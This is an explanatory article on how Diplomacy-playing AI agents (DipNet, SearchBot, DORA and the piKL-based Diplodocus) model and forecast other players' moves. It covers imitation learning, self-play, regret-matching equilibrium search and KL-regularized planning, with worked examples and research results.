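# How Diplomacy-playing AI systems model other players' intentions

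## The game of Diplomacy and what it takes to predict another player

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in the 1950s. Each player runs one power (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey) and tries to take over most of the map. Players spend much of the game bargaining, forming alliances and promising one another help, but the rules don't require them to keep their word.

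Computer scientists have written programs that play Diplomacy since the 1980s. The best known is Cicero, which Meta published in 2022 and which negotiated with human opponents in ordinary English. Any such program needs to predict what the six other players will do. Programs have based these predictions on rules written by their designers, records of human games, and their own practice games.

### The rules

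The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain a supply center. A power can keep one army or fleet for each center it owns. Every power starts with three centers, except Russia, which starts with four, so 12 are unowned. A game year has a spring turn and a fall turn, and centers change hands only after the fall turn. A player who holds 18 centers, a majority, wins outright. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the draw for countries at the start is the only element of chance.

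Each turn, a player orders each of their units to hold its position, move to a neighboring province, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. All seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Every unit has the same strength and a province has room for only one, so two lone units heading for the same place block each other, which players call a bounce. Support breaks the tie, because a supporting unit stays put and adds its strength to another unit's move or defense. The supported unit may belong to a different player.

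Support is fragile, though. The order has to name exactly the move that the other unit makes: if an army in Munich goes to Tyrolia while its helper supports a move to Silesia, the help counts for nothing. An attack on the helper also cancels its support, even if the attack itself fails. (The exception is an attack from the province at which the support is aimed, which has to drive the helper out to have this effect.)

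In the standard game, full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate privately before they write their orders. They may say anything, and no agreement binds them. In one example of a lie from the rulebook, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army in Prussia will leave, then orders it to hold. The German army in Berlin therefore cannot move to Prussia, and the German fleet that was to take its place in Berlin cannot move either.

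In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat, players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter. Paquette's group chose this variant so that a program could learn the game's mechanics before also having to learn language.

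Experienced players often end in a draw, because the others tend to combine against whoever is close to 18. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, give the two usual ways to score one. Draw-size scoring splits the win equally among the survivors. Sum-of-squares scoring, which most of the AI research uses, gives each player a share in proportion to the square of their centers:

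score of player *i* = C*ᵢ*² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centers would score about 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15. An outright winner scores 1 and the other players score 0. The scores always add up to 1, so the average in a seven-player game is 1/7, or about 0.143, and a program must score above that to count as better than the other players. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the Cicero paper, that their games stopped at the end of 1908 whether or not anyone had won, so the formula decided most results.

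Squaring the center counts also makes a player's score depend on how rivals' centers are divided. A player with 10 centers scores 0.26 if two rivals hold 12 each, but 0.23 if they hold 17 and 7, so helping the weaker rival can raise a player's own score.

### A promise on the French border

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rules with a position in western Europe. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and Italy has one in Piedmont, next to Marseilles. France orders its Paris army into Burgundy, which is empty, and Germany orders its Munich army there too. Without support, the two moves are equally strong and neither army gets in. If Marseilles supports the move from Paris, France has a strength of two against Germany's one and takes Burgundy.

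Suppose Italy has promised to leave Marseilles alone. If Italy keeps the promise, the French move succeeds because Germany cannot stop it alone. If Italy attacks Marseilles instead, the support fails and nobody enters Burgundy.

France also has a tempting alternative, which is to send the Marseilles army to take Spain, a free supply center. That leaves Marseilles empty. With Paris and Munich both moving on Burgundy in every case, and nobody else going to Spain, the possible results are these:

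| | Italy keeps its promise | Italy attacks Marseilles |
|---|---|---|
| Marseilles supports Paris | France enters Burgundy | Burgundy stays empty; France keeps Marseilles |
| Marseilles moves to Spain | Burgundy stays empty; France gains Spain | Burgundy stays empty; France gains Spain but Italy takes Marseilles |

Neither French order is best in both columns, so the French player needs to predict what Italy will do. The Italian player has much the same problem, because an attack on Marseilles wins a center if the French army leaves but gains no territory if it stays.

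### Why safe play is not enough

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, meaning the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. France and Italy cannot both win, but both may do better this year by leaving each other alone and fighting elsewhere. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) points out that pure conflict hardly exists outside two-player games, because a third player nearly always gives some pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. This is true of Diplomacy even though the players' scores always add up to 1.

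When two players compete for a fixed total, one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann showed in 1928 that in a balanced game of this kind, some strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A chess or poker program can look for that strategy by practicing against itself, without studying its opponent. The guarantee does not hold with seven players, because several can join forces against one and because many workable ways to cooperate are incompatible with each other. For example, two allies attacking a third player have to settle which unit moves and which one supports. Either arrangement is stable once both expect it, but Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, note that a player who follows one arrangement among people used to the other will fail to match them and do badly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the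 Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, say that once a game involves cooperation, a program that practices against itself is not guaranteed to do well with humans, even with infinite computation.

### Three meanings of "modeling intentions"

A program that "models Italy's intentions" could be doing any of three things. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish between understanding another agent's behavior, its preferences, and its beliefs about others' beliefs.

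The most basic kind of prediction is action prediction, in which the program assigns probabilities to Italy's possible next orders. It can do this without modeling why Italy would give them. For example, it may have learned only that Italian armies in Piedmont attack Marseilles about 30% of the time.

Goal modeling goes further by representing what Italy is trying to achieve, or its plan over several turns, and inferring its likely orders from that. Belief modeling represents what Italy thinks about the program's own side, including whether Italy trusts France, what it has heard, and what it expects France to do. In the Marseilles position, Italy gains from attacking only if the French army leaves, so a French player trying to predict the attack has to consider what Italy expects of France. The main text of *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, says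 that an agent also has to allow for players who break their word and players who doubt the agent's own honesty.

Accuracy on ordinary positions is enough to show that a program can predict actions, but a useful test of whether it models goals is to change the circumstances. Suppose Italy is set on taking Marseilles and a French army now blocks Piedmont. A program that represents Italy's goal should start to expect an Italian fleet in the Gulf of Lyon, the sea off Marseilles. A program that has only learned how often players make each move will also expect this if its records contain enough similar positions, so the test has to use rare or new positions.

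A test of belief modeling would hold the board and Italy's goals fixed and vary only what Italy knows. Suppose France and Austria have privately agreed to attack Venice, and Italy learns of the plan in only one version of the game. A program that represents Italy's beliefs should expect Italy to strengthen its defense of Venice only in that version. A program without that ability might make the same forecast in both. It might even let its own knowledge of the plan affect the forecast and expect Italy to defend against an attack Italy doesn't know about.

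Doing well at Diplomacy doesn't prove that a program models the other players' intentions. Dafoe's group count a strategy as showing understanding even when the prediction is only implicit in it. Their example is tit-for-tat, a rule for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat deters betrayal quite well, even though it contains no representation of the other player. A Diplomacy program that never antagonizes a strong neighbor could likewise be following a rule that happens to work.

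### The parts of a learned player

Descriptions of almost every Diplomacy program since 2019 use the machine learning term "policy", which means a probability distribution over the actions a player might take in a given situation. A policy for an army in Piedmont might give holding a probability of 0.6, attacking Marseilles 0.3, and moving to Tyrolia 0.1. In practice, a policy must cover all of a player's units at once. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from, so a neural network computes the probabilities as needed.

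Behavioral cloning trains a network to predict what human players did. The network receives a position from a recorded game and assigns probabilities to the possible orders. Training then adjusts the network slightly to make the human's actual choice more likely. After millions of these adjustments, the network can forecast human play, and a program can also use it as its own policy by picking orders with the same probabilities.

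Self-play is reinforcement learning in which an agent improves by playing copies of itself. It does not require data from human games. As the agent trains, it becomes more likely to choose orders that lead to better scores.

A value function estimates each player's expected final score from a given position. Gray and colleagues built one that takes in the board and returns seven expected scores that add up to 1, as the actual final scores do.

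Policies and value functions work together when a program weighs a move. Anthony and colleagues define the worth of an action as the average value of the positions it could lead to, with each position weighted by how likely the other players are to bring it about:

worth of action *a* = sum over the others' possible orders *b* of [probability of *b* × value of the position after *a* and *b*]

The French choice can be worked through again with invented numbers. France's value function gives 0.19 if the supported move gets into Burgundy and 0.15 if Italy spoils it. Taking Spain is worth 0.21 if Italy keeps its promise and 0.12 if Italy breaks it and Marseilles falls. If France puts the chance that Italy keeps its promise at 0.7, support is worth 0.178 and Spain 0.183, so the army should take Spain. At 0.5, the values are 0.170 and 0.165, so it should stay and support. The board is the same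 in both cases, but the better order changes when France's estimate crosses 0.6.

### Where a model of other players comes from

That opinion has to come from somewhere, and there are three possible sources.

A model of another player can be hand-specified, meaning that its designers wrote the rules. They might assume that a player keeps a promise unless breaking it wins a center, or that every broken agreement lowers trust by a set amount. Early negotiating programs relied on rules of this kind. Anyone can read such a model and see why it made a forecast, but it covers only what its designers thought of. Broad assumptions about people, such as that every player tries to maximize their score, are also hand-specified, and they are not always true.

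A model can learn to imitate human play from game records, usually through behavioral cloning. It picks up conventions that nobody specified, such as which of two allied armies normally moves and which supports. But Bakhtin and colleagues describe pure cloning as brittle, because a model trained on conversations and moves together may learn coincidental connections between them.

A program can also learn to predict other players through reward, by training to improve its own score. In self-play, it learns to expect a copy of itself in Italy's seat. This can produce strong play that no human record contains, and the forecasts are good to the extent that the real Italy plays like the copy. The gap between the program's play and human play is plainest in language, because a program that had to invent negotiation from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

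Many programs combine these sources, so each part has to be examined separately. A program might clone its policy from human games, learn its value function through self-play, and combine the two with a formula that assumes people try to score points. When that program predicts an attack on Marseilles, the prediction may come from what people usually do in such positions, the score its value function estimates for Italy, or the designers' assumption that Italy wants points. Researchers can't tell which from the prediction alone. They have to remove a part or retrain it on different data, then check whether the program still predicts the attack.

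## DipNet, SearchBot and DORA, no-press agents trained with and without human games

Three programs built between 2019 and 2021 show what human game records contribute to a Diplomacy agent. DipNet imitates human players, SearchBot plans ahead using a model that imitates them, and DORA learned the game without human records. All three play without messages, so they can learn about another player only from the board and that player's past orders.

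### DipNet and the imitation of human orders

Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet on 156,468 games that people played online. Players could send private messages in about two-thirds of these games, but the records contain only the moves.

DipNet takes as input the current board and every player's orders from the last movement turn. For each province, the board data lists the unit there, its owner, and the owner of any supply center. The designers also hand-coded a hint about alliances into the order data. For example, when an army in Marseilles supports a move from Paris to Burgundy, the entry includes which power is being helped and which power, if any, holds Burgundy. Paquette's group found that one turn of orders was enough to infer who was currently friendly with whom. Anthony and colleagues later replaced these labels with the previous board and the orders themselves, made some other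 changes, and predicted human moves 4–5% more accurately, so a network apparently doesn't need the hint.

DipNet uses this information to predict one power's orders, unit by unit. Each prediction depends on the orders DipNet has already chosen for that power's other units, so if Paris moves to Burgundy, Marseilles can support it. On games outside its training data, DipNet picked the human's order for a unit 61.3% of the time when given the human's actual orders for the earlier units, and 47.5% when given its own predictions for them. An untrained copy scored between 6% and 7%. DipNet got a player's whole set of orders right 23.5% of the time.

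Most of this accuracy comes from the position itself. When the researchers withheld the last turn's orders, accuracy for a single unit fell by only one or two percentage points. The last turn's orders mattered more for predicting support orders late in a long sequence. For the sixteenth unit, DipNet predicted 32.2% of support orders correctly with the last turn's orders and 25.9% without them.

DipNet uses its predictions as its moves. When it plays France, it doesn't predict what Italy will do. Italy affects its choice only through the habits it learned from the people in its records. If they tended to keep an army in Marseilles when an Italian army was next door, DipNet will tend to do so too.

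Albert, the strongest program before DipNet, used hand-written rules to estimate each order's chance of success and to build trust and alliances with other powers, even without messages. One DipNet playing against six Alberts won 28.9% of 208 games, while one Albert playing against six DipNets won 5.8% of 278. DipNet, which had no separate model of other players, thus did much better than Albert, which had an explicit model of trust. DipNet may have handled its neighbors better or just had better tactics.

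To measure cooperation directly, Paquette's group counted how often players supported a foreign power's unit and how often that support was decisive, meaning the attack or defense would have failed without it. The last column below is the product of these two figures.

| | Support orders that went to another power | Share of these that were decisive | Decisive foreign supports per 1,000 support orders |
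|---|---|---|---|
| People, with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| People, without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |

People supported each other about equally often with and without messages, but their support was three times as likely to be decisive when they could talk. Some of the indecisive supports in silent games may have been signals of the kind that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes, rather than mistakes.

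For the last row of the table, Paquette's group trained the finished DipNet further by self-play, rewarding it for gaining centers and for its final result. This made it stronger in some ways. One self-play version won 14.0% of games against six imitation versions, while one imitation version won 6.2% against six self-play versions. But the self-play version supported other powers more often and less effectively. The researchers concluded that DipNet had learned from people how to coordinate support, and that this skill seemed to decay once it practiced only against itself.

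### One turn of SearchBot's search

A network that can predict any power's orders can also forecast what the other six players will do. Gray and colleagues built SearchBot on this idea. They trained an imitation policy, which they call the blueprint, on 46,148 online games, and also trained a value function on human games. Paquette's group had trained DipNet only on players who finished with at least seven centers, which makes sense for a program that only has to choose its own moves. Gray's group pointed out that a program forecasting its rivals also has to predict the losing ones, so they used players with above-average ratings, whether they won or not.

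On each turn SearchBot does the following:

1. The blueprint lists likely orders for all seven players. SearchBot usually keeps five complete sets of orders for each unit that a player has, so a player with three units gets the 15 likeliest sets. It ignores everything else.
2. Every player starts with equal probabilities on the sets in their list. SearchBot draws one set for each player, which gives one way the turn could go.
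3. For each player, SearchBot works out what every set on the list would have scored if the other six players had kept to the orders drawn. To do this, it resolves the turn, lets the blueprint play all seven powers for two or three more movement turns, and takes the expected scores from the value function.
4. SearchBot keeps a running total for each set, called its regret. The total goes up when the set would have beaten the player's current mix of choices and down when it would have done worse. In the next round, each player picks sets in proportion to their positive regret.
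5. SearchBot repeats the drawing, scoring and updating between 256 and 4,096 times, which takes from 2 to 20 minutes. It then draws its own orders from the probabilities in the final round.

In symbols, the update in each round is:

new regret of *a* = old regret of *a* + (score of *a* − average score of the player's current mix)

The French decision from the previous section can show how this works, using the same invented values. Supporting the move into Burgundy is worth 0.19 if Italy keeps its promise and 0.15 if it doesn't, and taking Spain is worth 0.21 or 0.12. France starts at 50% for each. Suppose the first draw has Italy keeping its promise. France's mix then averages 0.20, so Spain's regret becomes +0.01 and support's becomes −0.01, and in the next round France always takes Spain. Suppose Italy now attacks. Spain scores 0.12, which is also the average of the mix, so its regret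 stays at +0.01. Support would have scored 0.03 more, which brings its regret to +0.02. France therefore chooses support two-thirds of the time in the third round. (SearchBot also gives later rounds more weight, which this example leaves out.)

Italy's probabilities are changing in the same way. If attacking leaves Italy worse off when the French army stays put, the averages over many rounds settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. France has no reason to prefer either order only when Italy keeps its promise 60% of the time, the same break-even point as before. So the search produces a forecast of Italy's behavior without any evidence about how honest Italy's players tend to be. The 60% comes entirely from the scores, assuming that both sides play for points and expect each other to do so.

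Human records still determine which orders SearchBot considers and how it predicts the game will continue, but once an order is on the list, how often people choose it has no further influence. Gray's group published one run of the search for the opening turn in which the forecast moved far from the records. The blueprint gave a 62% probability to Turkey moving its Smyrna army to Constantinople and its other two units in the most usual way. It gave 25% to the same plan with the Smyrna army going to Armenia, on Russia's border. After 512 rounds, the search gave Constantinople 3% and Armenia 83%, because Armenia's expected score was slightly higher (0.138 against 0.128). A SearchBot playing Russia would therefore prepare for a move to Armenia that people make about a quarter of the time.

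This does not seem to have hurt it much. SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on the popular site webDiplomacy and scored 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. The researchers kept improving it during those three months, so the result covers more than one version. They also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of a program. The two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot.

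BRBot is a simpler program that skips the equilibrium computation and picks the best reply to the moves the blueprint predicts for everyone else. Among six blueprint players it scored 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%, because those predictions were correct. Among six SearchBots it scored only 11.1%. Computing an equilibrium gives up some points against predictable players but protects against opponents that also search.

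SearchBot's clearest weakness was that it sometimes kept attacking players it needed as allies when another power was about to win. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed seven of its games, blamed it for letting a rival win one of them. Gray's group suggested that the order that would have saved the game might not have been on the list of candidate orders, or that the game records might have contained too few late-game positions. They also suggested that a network that sees only the board and the latest orders cannot adequately predict how players will behave after being attacked. The search looks at only one turn and relies on the blueprint for later turns, so it accounts for a victim's lasting grudge only if the blueprint reproduces it.

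### From a human start to no human data

Anthony and colleagues were the first to get large gains from reinforcement learning in the full seven-player game. Their method, best response policy iteration, also starts with a network that imitates people. For each position in a practice game, the program samples candidate orders for a player, tries them against orders sampled from earlier versions of the network, and keeps the candidate that does best on average. A new network learns to copy these choices, and the cycle repeats. In the versions they tested, half of the candidates came from the original imitation network, which kept human-like orders in training throughout.

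"Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration" reports that a single agent of FPPI-2, the variant considered strongest, scored 19.4% against six DipNets, which imitate human players. A single DipNet scored 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents. Another variant, FPPI-1, did better than FPPI-2 against DipNets, at 26.4%, but scored only 4.5% against six FPPI-2 agents.

In 2021 Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration), without any human data. It starts from untrained networks and plays against copies of itself. At each position, one network proposes orders for every player. Regret matching, the procedure that SearchBot uses, then finds an approximate equilibrium among those orders. The copies mostly follow that equilibrium, with some random exploration. Training moves the value function toward the expected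 scores under the equilibrium, and the proposal network toward the orders that are most likely under it.

The hard part is finding good orders that the network has never proposed. In one game as France, an earlier version of DORA treated its army deep in Austrian territory as safe. Austria had more than 4 million legal sets of orders, and only two would drive the army out. Human opponents soon found a reply that worked, which the agent had missed. DORA therefore takes orders that already look good, randomly changes those of a few neighboring units, and adds the best result to its list of candidates if it improves the expected score enough. The final version found the Austrian reply without any extra search.

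DORA was first tested on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which uses the normal map and rules. It faced five of the variant's leading players, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, and they could practice against it as much as they wanted beforehand. In 26 official games, DORA won all 13 as Austria and 73% of those as France, the much harder side. Its average was 87%, or 78% after correcting for lucky random choices, and both figures are well above human level.

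However, a program that the researchers trained purely to defeat DORA won 90.5% of its games. DORA had found a strategy that strong humans couldn't beat, but not the unbeatable one that must exist by von Neumann's theorem. The same approach has since worked in other two-player games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained without human demonstrations spent two months at the top of the public one-on-one ladder for Generals.io, an online strategy game.

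### One agent among six of another kind

Bakhtin's group then trained DORA for the full game and tested single agents against six copies of a different agent. They also trained HumanDNVI-NPU, listed in the table as the human-started agent. It learns by similar self-play but starts from human-imitation networks and takes its candidate orders from human play throughout training. Each row gives the lone agent's score, where an equal share would be 14.3%.

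| Lone agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

A lone DORA earned less than an equal share against six SearchBots, and a lone SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs. Since each does badly when outnumbered by the other, neither program is simply stronger.

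The DipNet column better shows how little DORA's skill helped among human-like players. Bakhtin's group also trained a plain imitation network with DORA's newer design but no planning, and it scored 23.4% among six DipNets, about the same as DORA. Among six SearchBots, that network scored only 2.1% while DORA scored 11.0%, so DORA evidently coped better with planners than a pure imitator did.

The researchers then trained DORA a second time, changing only the random starting point. One original DORA playing against six of the new ones scored 7.5%, and one new DORA against six originals scored 3.2%. The two versions did about as badly against each other as unrelated agents would, even though they were trained by the same method.

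### Why separately trained agents fail together

DORA's two results come from the same kind of training, so the difference between them must come from the number of players. In a two-player game with a fixed total, players can safely combine strategies from different equilibria. Suppose *v* is the highest score the first player can guarantee. Any equilibrium strategy for the first player earns at least *v* against every opponent, and any equilibrium strategy for the second player holds the first to at most *v*. The score is therefore *v* even if the two strategies come from separate training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes optimal policies in such games as interchangeable, at least against optimal opponents.

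This argument no longer holds with three players, as we can see by adding scores to the earlier problem of which ally moves and which supports. Suppose Austria and Italy can jointly attack Turkey, and the three scores always add up to 1. If one ally moves and the other supports that move, the attack succeeds, each ally gets 1/2 and Turkey gets nothing. Otherwise, the attack fails and everyone gets 1/3.

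Both arrangements are equilibria, because an ally who switches alone drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Suppose one pair of programs has settled on the first arrangement and another pair on the second, and the pairs then swap their Italian players. All of the programs now get 1/3, even though each still follows a strategy that was optimal with its original partner. The newcomer is also the least useful ally on the board, and in a longer game, neighbors that can coordinate with each other may well attack it. That would help to explain scores as low as 1%.

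Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had made the general argument in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018). They treat a social convention as one of several possible equilibria, and found simple games in which self-play reached different, incompatible ones. The same problem occurs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes a small version in which a hint can come to mean either of two actions, and groups that learned separately may interpret it in opposite ways.

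More self-play does not fix this, because a program that trains only with copies of itself always plays with partners who share its conventions, so it never loses points for having unusual ones. The conventions it learns depend on its starting point and on chance early in training.

A program that relied on self-play beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, so having more than two players does not by itself make self-play fail. Anthony's group pointed out that poker players often fold until only two remain, and that the rules forbid them to team up. Diplomacy players have to cooperate to make progress, so they depend much more on what others expect of them.

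### What competition taught DORA

Through competition, DORA developed tactics that appeared in no record of human games, and these were enough to beat the best human players in the two-player game. But an agent trained to score points learns only what helps against the opponents it faces. Human players learn to read a common support signal because they lose centers when they misread it. DORA's opponents never used that signal the way humans do, so DORA had nothing to gain from learning it.

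Further self-play training could lower the agents' scores against human-like players. The human-started agent's score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000, although its candidate orders still came from human play. A version that could also change its candidate orders during training had fallen to 18.6% after 300,000 updates.

These tests all used programs as stand-ins for people, a common practice because human testing is expensive, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) notes. However, an imitation may not preserve every convention that people follow. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tested a retrained DORA against real players in a tournament with one program and six humans in each game. The players knew that a program was present but not which power it controlled. Over 50 games, DORA scored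 13% (±3 points) and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games, although it had dominated the best two-player specialists.

### Did DORA model its own kind well?

On a more generous reading, competition may have taught DORA to model other players, and to model agents like itself very well, but it had never trained with people. If so, the method needs better training partners rather than a different source of knowledge.

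Bakhtin et al. (2022) measured how often each agent's preferred orders matched those of people in about 630 games that had not been used for imitation training. DORA matched them far less often than an agent whose training had kept it close to human play, so its poor results with people went along with poor predictions of what they would do. Three expert players also reviewed its tournament games without knowing which program was which. One saw sensible attempts to signal cooperation but thought that DORA misjudged what humans would do and made no allowance for vindictiveness. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to predict that Russia would not attack.

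DORA could predict only the play that developed in its own training run. Two separately trained DORA agents did badly when they played together, even though they had the same design, rules and goal.

DORA forecasts its rivals' orders by running its own calculation from their positions, with its own value function and its own list of likely orders. When the rivals are copies of DORA, the forecast is good almost by construction, which makes its accuracy less impressive. DORA's designers specified by hand that every player looks for the same equilibrium, and DORA learned the likely orders and values used in that search through self-play. It sees the previous turn's orders, so it can respond to a hostile move, but it learned those responses by playing copies of itself too. It doesn't keep a separate estimate of each rival's style of play and refine it during the game.

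DORA may also have struggled partly because it was a weak player. Its seven-player network was smaller than the two-player one because the full game requires much more computation. In a related experiment, Bakhtin's group took an agent trained from scratch and added a short period of training with the search for new orders. Its score among six SearchBots rose from 3.5% to 8.0%. Conventions had not stopped that agent from improving, so better training might have helped DORA too. One of the experts criticized DORA's bad openings and poor defense, and another criticized its easily avoidable blunders, even when it was working alone. An odd opening might make sense among DORAs, but a blunder that involves no other player is harder to explain by different conventions.

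DORA learned to play well in games where every player reasoned as it did, and this ability carried over to games with people only where cooperation didn't matter. Lack of skill probably explains some of the gap in the seven-player game, but it can't explain why SearchBot and a second DORA also failed when playing among copies of the original DORA.

The human-started agent used self-play similar to DORA's but scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0%, which suggests that DORA was held back by its lack of human data. Some of the gain must come from not having to discover good orders from scratch. Human games also show which of the many workable conventions people use. Learning this may not take much data, since a small number of observations was enough to steer self-play to the right convention in the simple games that Lerer and Peysakhovich studied. Meta's researchers kept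 using human data in their later agents. Their next planning method, piKL, penalizes strategies for departing from human play, and Brown and colleagues cite DORA's failure among people as a reason for training Cicero to stay close to it.

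## Diplodocus and the assumption that people play partly by habit

DipNet reproduces what people usually do, while SearchBot and DORA compute what players would do if they all calculated their best move. Neither approach matches how people play very well. Someone who has left a neighbor alone for three years will probably do so again, but may attack if the neighbor leaves two centers undefended. A planning method called piKL combines habit and gain in one formula. In 2022 Meta used it to build Diplodocus, a no-press agent that came first in a tournament with human players.

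### Where imitation falls short

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the known problem that a network trained to imitate strong players tends to play worse than they do. One of its examples is Maia, a family of chess networks that each imitate players of a particular rating. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is clearly weaker than those players except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. Presumably people work out some moves at the board, and a network that only recognizes familiar patterns misses them.

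If so, adding some planning should improve the predictions. The researchers combined Maia with a search that looks ahead but favors moves to which Maia assigns a high probability. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100. In professional Go games, a similar search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the chess results fit the idea that stronger players plan more.

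This search works only when players take turns. Diplomacy players move simultaneously, so Jacob's group developed piKL, which uses the same kind of equilibrium search as SearchBot but biases it toward the moves people habitually make.

### The piKL formula

piKL assumes that each player chooses the policy π that maximizes

expected score of π − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the anchor policy, meaning the probabilities that an imitation network gives to the player's possible orders. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

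D(π ‖ τ) = sum over orders *a* of [π(*a*) × log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))]

The divergence is zero when the player does exactly what the anchor predicts, and it grows as the player favors orders that people rarely give. For example, a player who always chooses a set of orders that people choose a tenth of the time has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. Multiplying the divergence by the anchor strength λ gives the penalty in points. At λ = 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023 points, where winning the game is worth 1.

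If the expected score Q(*a*) of each order is known, there is a simple solution. At the best policy, a player can't gain by moving a little probability from one order to another, so Q(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)) must be the same for every order. Rearranging gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ)

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. With only two options, the odds of the better one are its odds under the anchor multiplied by exp(gain / λ). Brown and colleagues accordingly describe λ as the gain in expected score that makes a player *e* times (about 2.7 times) as likely, in terms of odds, to choose the better order.

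When λ is high, the multiplier stays close to 1 and piKL predicts habitual play, becoming identical to behavioral cloning when λ is infinite. When λ is low, even a tiny gain outweighs habit, so piKL predicts play for points. At zero, it becomes ordinary equilibrium search.

In SearchBot's forecast of Turkey's opening, Armenia's advantage of 0.01 in expected score was enough to override people's preference for sending the Smyrna army to Constantinople instead. If these were Turkey's only two plans, the imitation network's figures would give Armenia a 29% chance. With the same expected scores, piKL would raise this to 31% at λ = 0.1, 52% at λ = 0.01 and almost 100% at λ = 0.001.

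In a real search, the values of Q change because how good an order is depends on what everyone else does. Like SearchBot, piKL works in rounds, but it recalculates each player's policy from the formula, using the average score of each order so far. (The original version also divides by a temperature that shrinks over the rounds. Brown's group found that leaving it out makes little difference, and the formula above omits it.) The result approximates an equilibrium in which each player does as well as possible, given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from habit.

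Economists have a related model, the quantal response equilibrium, in which people make large mistakes less often than small ones. piKL reduces to this model if the anchor gives every order the same probability. A human anchor adds information about which orders people tend to give, whether or not those orders are mistakes.

### How well piKL predicted Diplomacy players

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 no-press games kept out of training. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than searches with no anchor and predicted people about 6% more accurately. DORA predicted only 29.1% of the human orders correctly, compared with 37.8% for the human-started agent from the same study.

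Keeping the search slightly closer to human habits made it stronger as well as more human. This makes sense in a game where others have to understand a player's moves to cooperate. When the researchers drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight agents, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search without an anchor and 7.9% for the imitation policy.

Planning improved predictions of people's moves in chess and Go, but in Diplomacy, piKL at best matched imitation. The Diplomacy results therefore don't show that assuming people also calculate makes them easier to predict. Brown and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that piKL models strong players better than imitation does in all of these games. For Diplomacy, that is true only if a good model of people must also play as well as they do.

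### From one λ to a population of types

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally habitual. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution over several values and called the result DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL. In each round of the search, every player draws a value of λ and chooses orders accordingly. Each value can be thought of as a type of player, from very habitual to very calculating, and no player knows another's type.

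Suppose Italy has promised to leave Marseilles alone. The anchor gives a probability of 0.9 to keeping the promise and 0.1 to a stab, the players' word for attacking someone who was relying on your cooperation. The stab would raise Italy's expected score by 0.02. Cicero, the later agent that negotiates in English, used six values of λ spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. They give these forecasts:

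| λ | Multiplier on the odds of a stab, exp(0.02 / λ) | Probability of a stab |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 485 million | 100% |
| 0.0031 | about 600 | 99% |
| 0.0098 | 7.7 | 46% |
| 0.031 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 0.096 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.07 | 11% |

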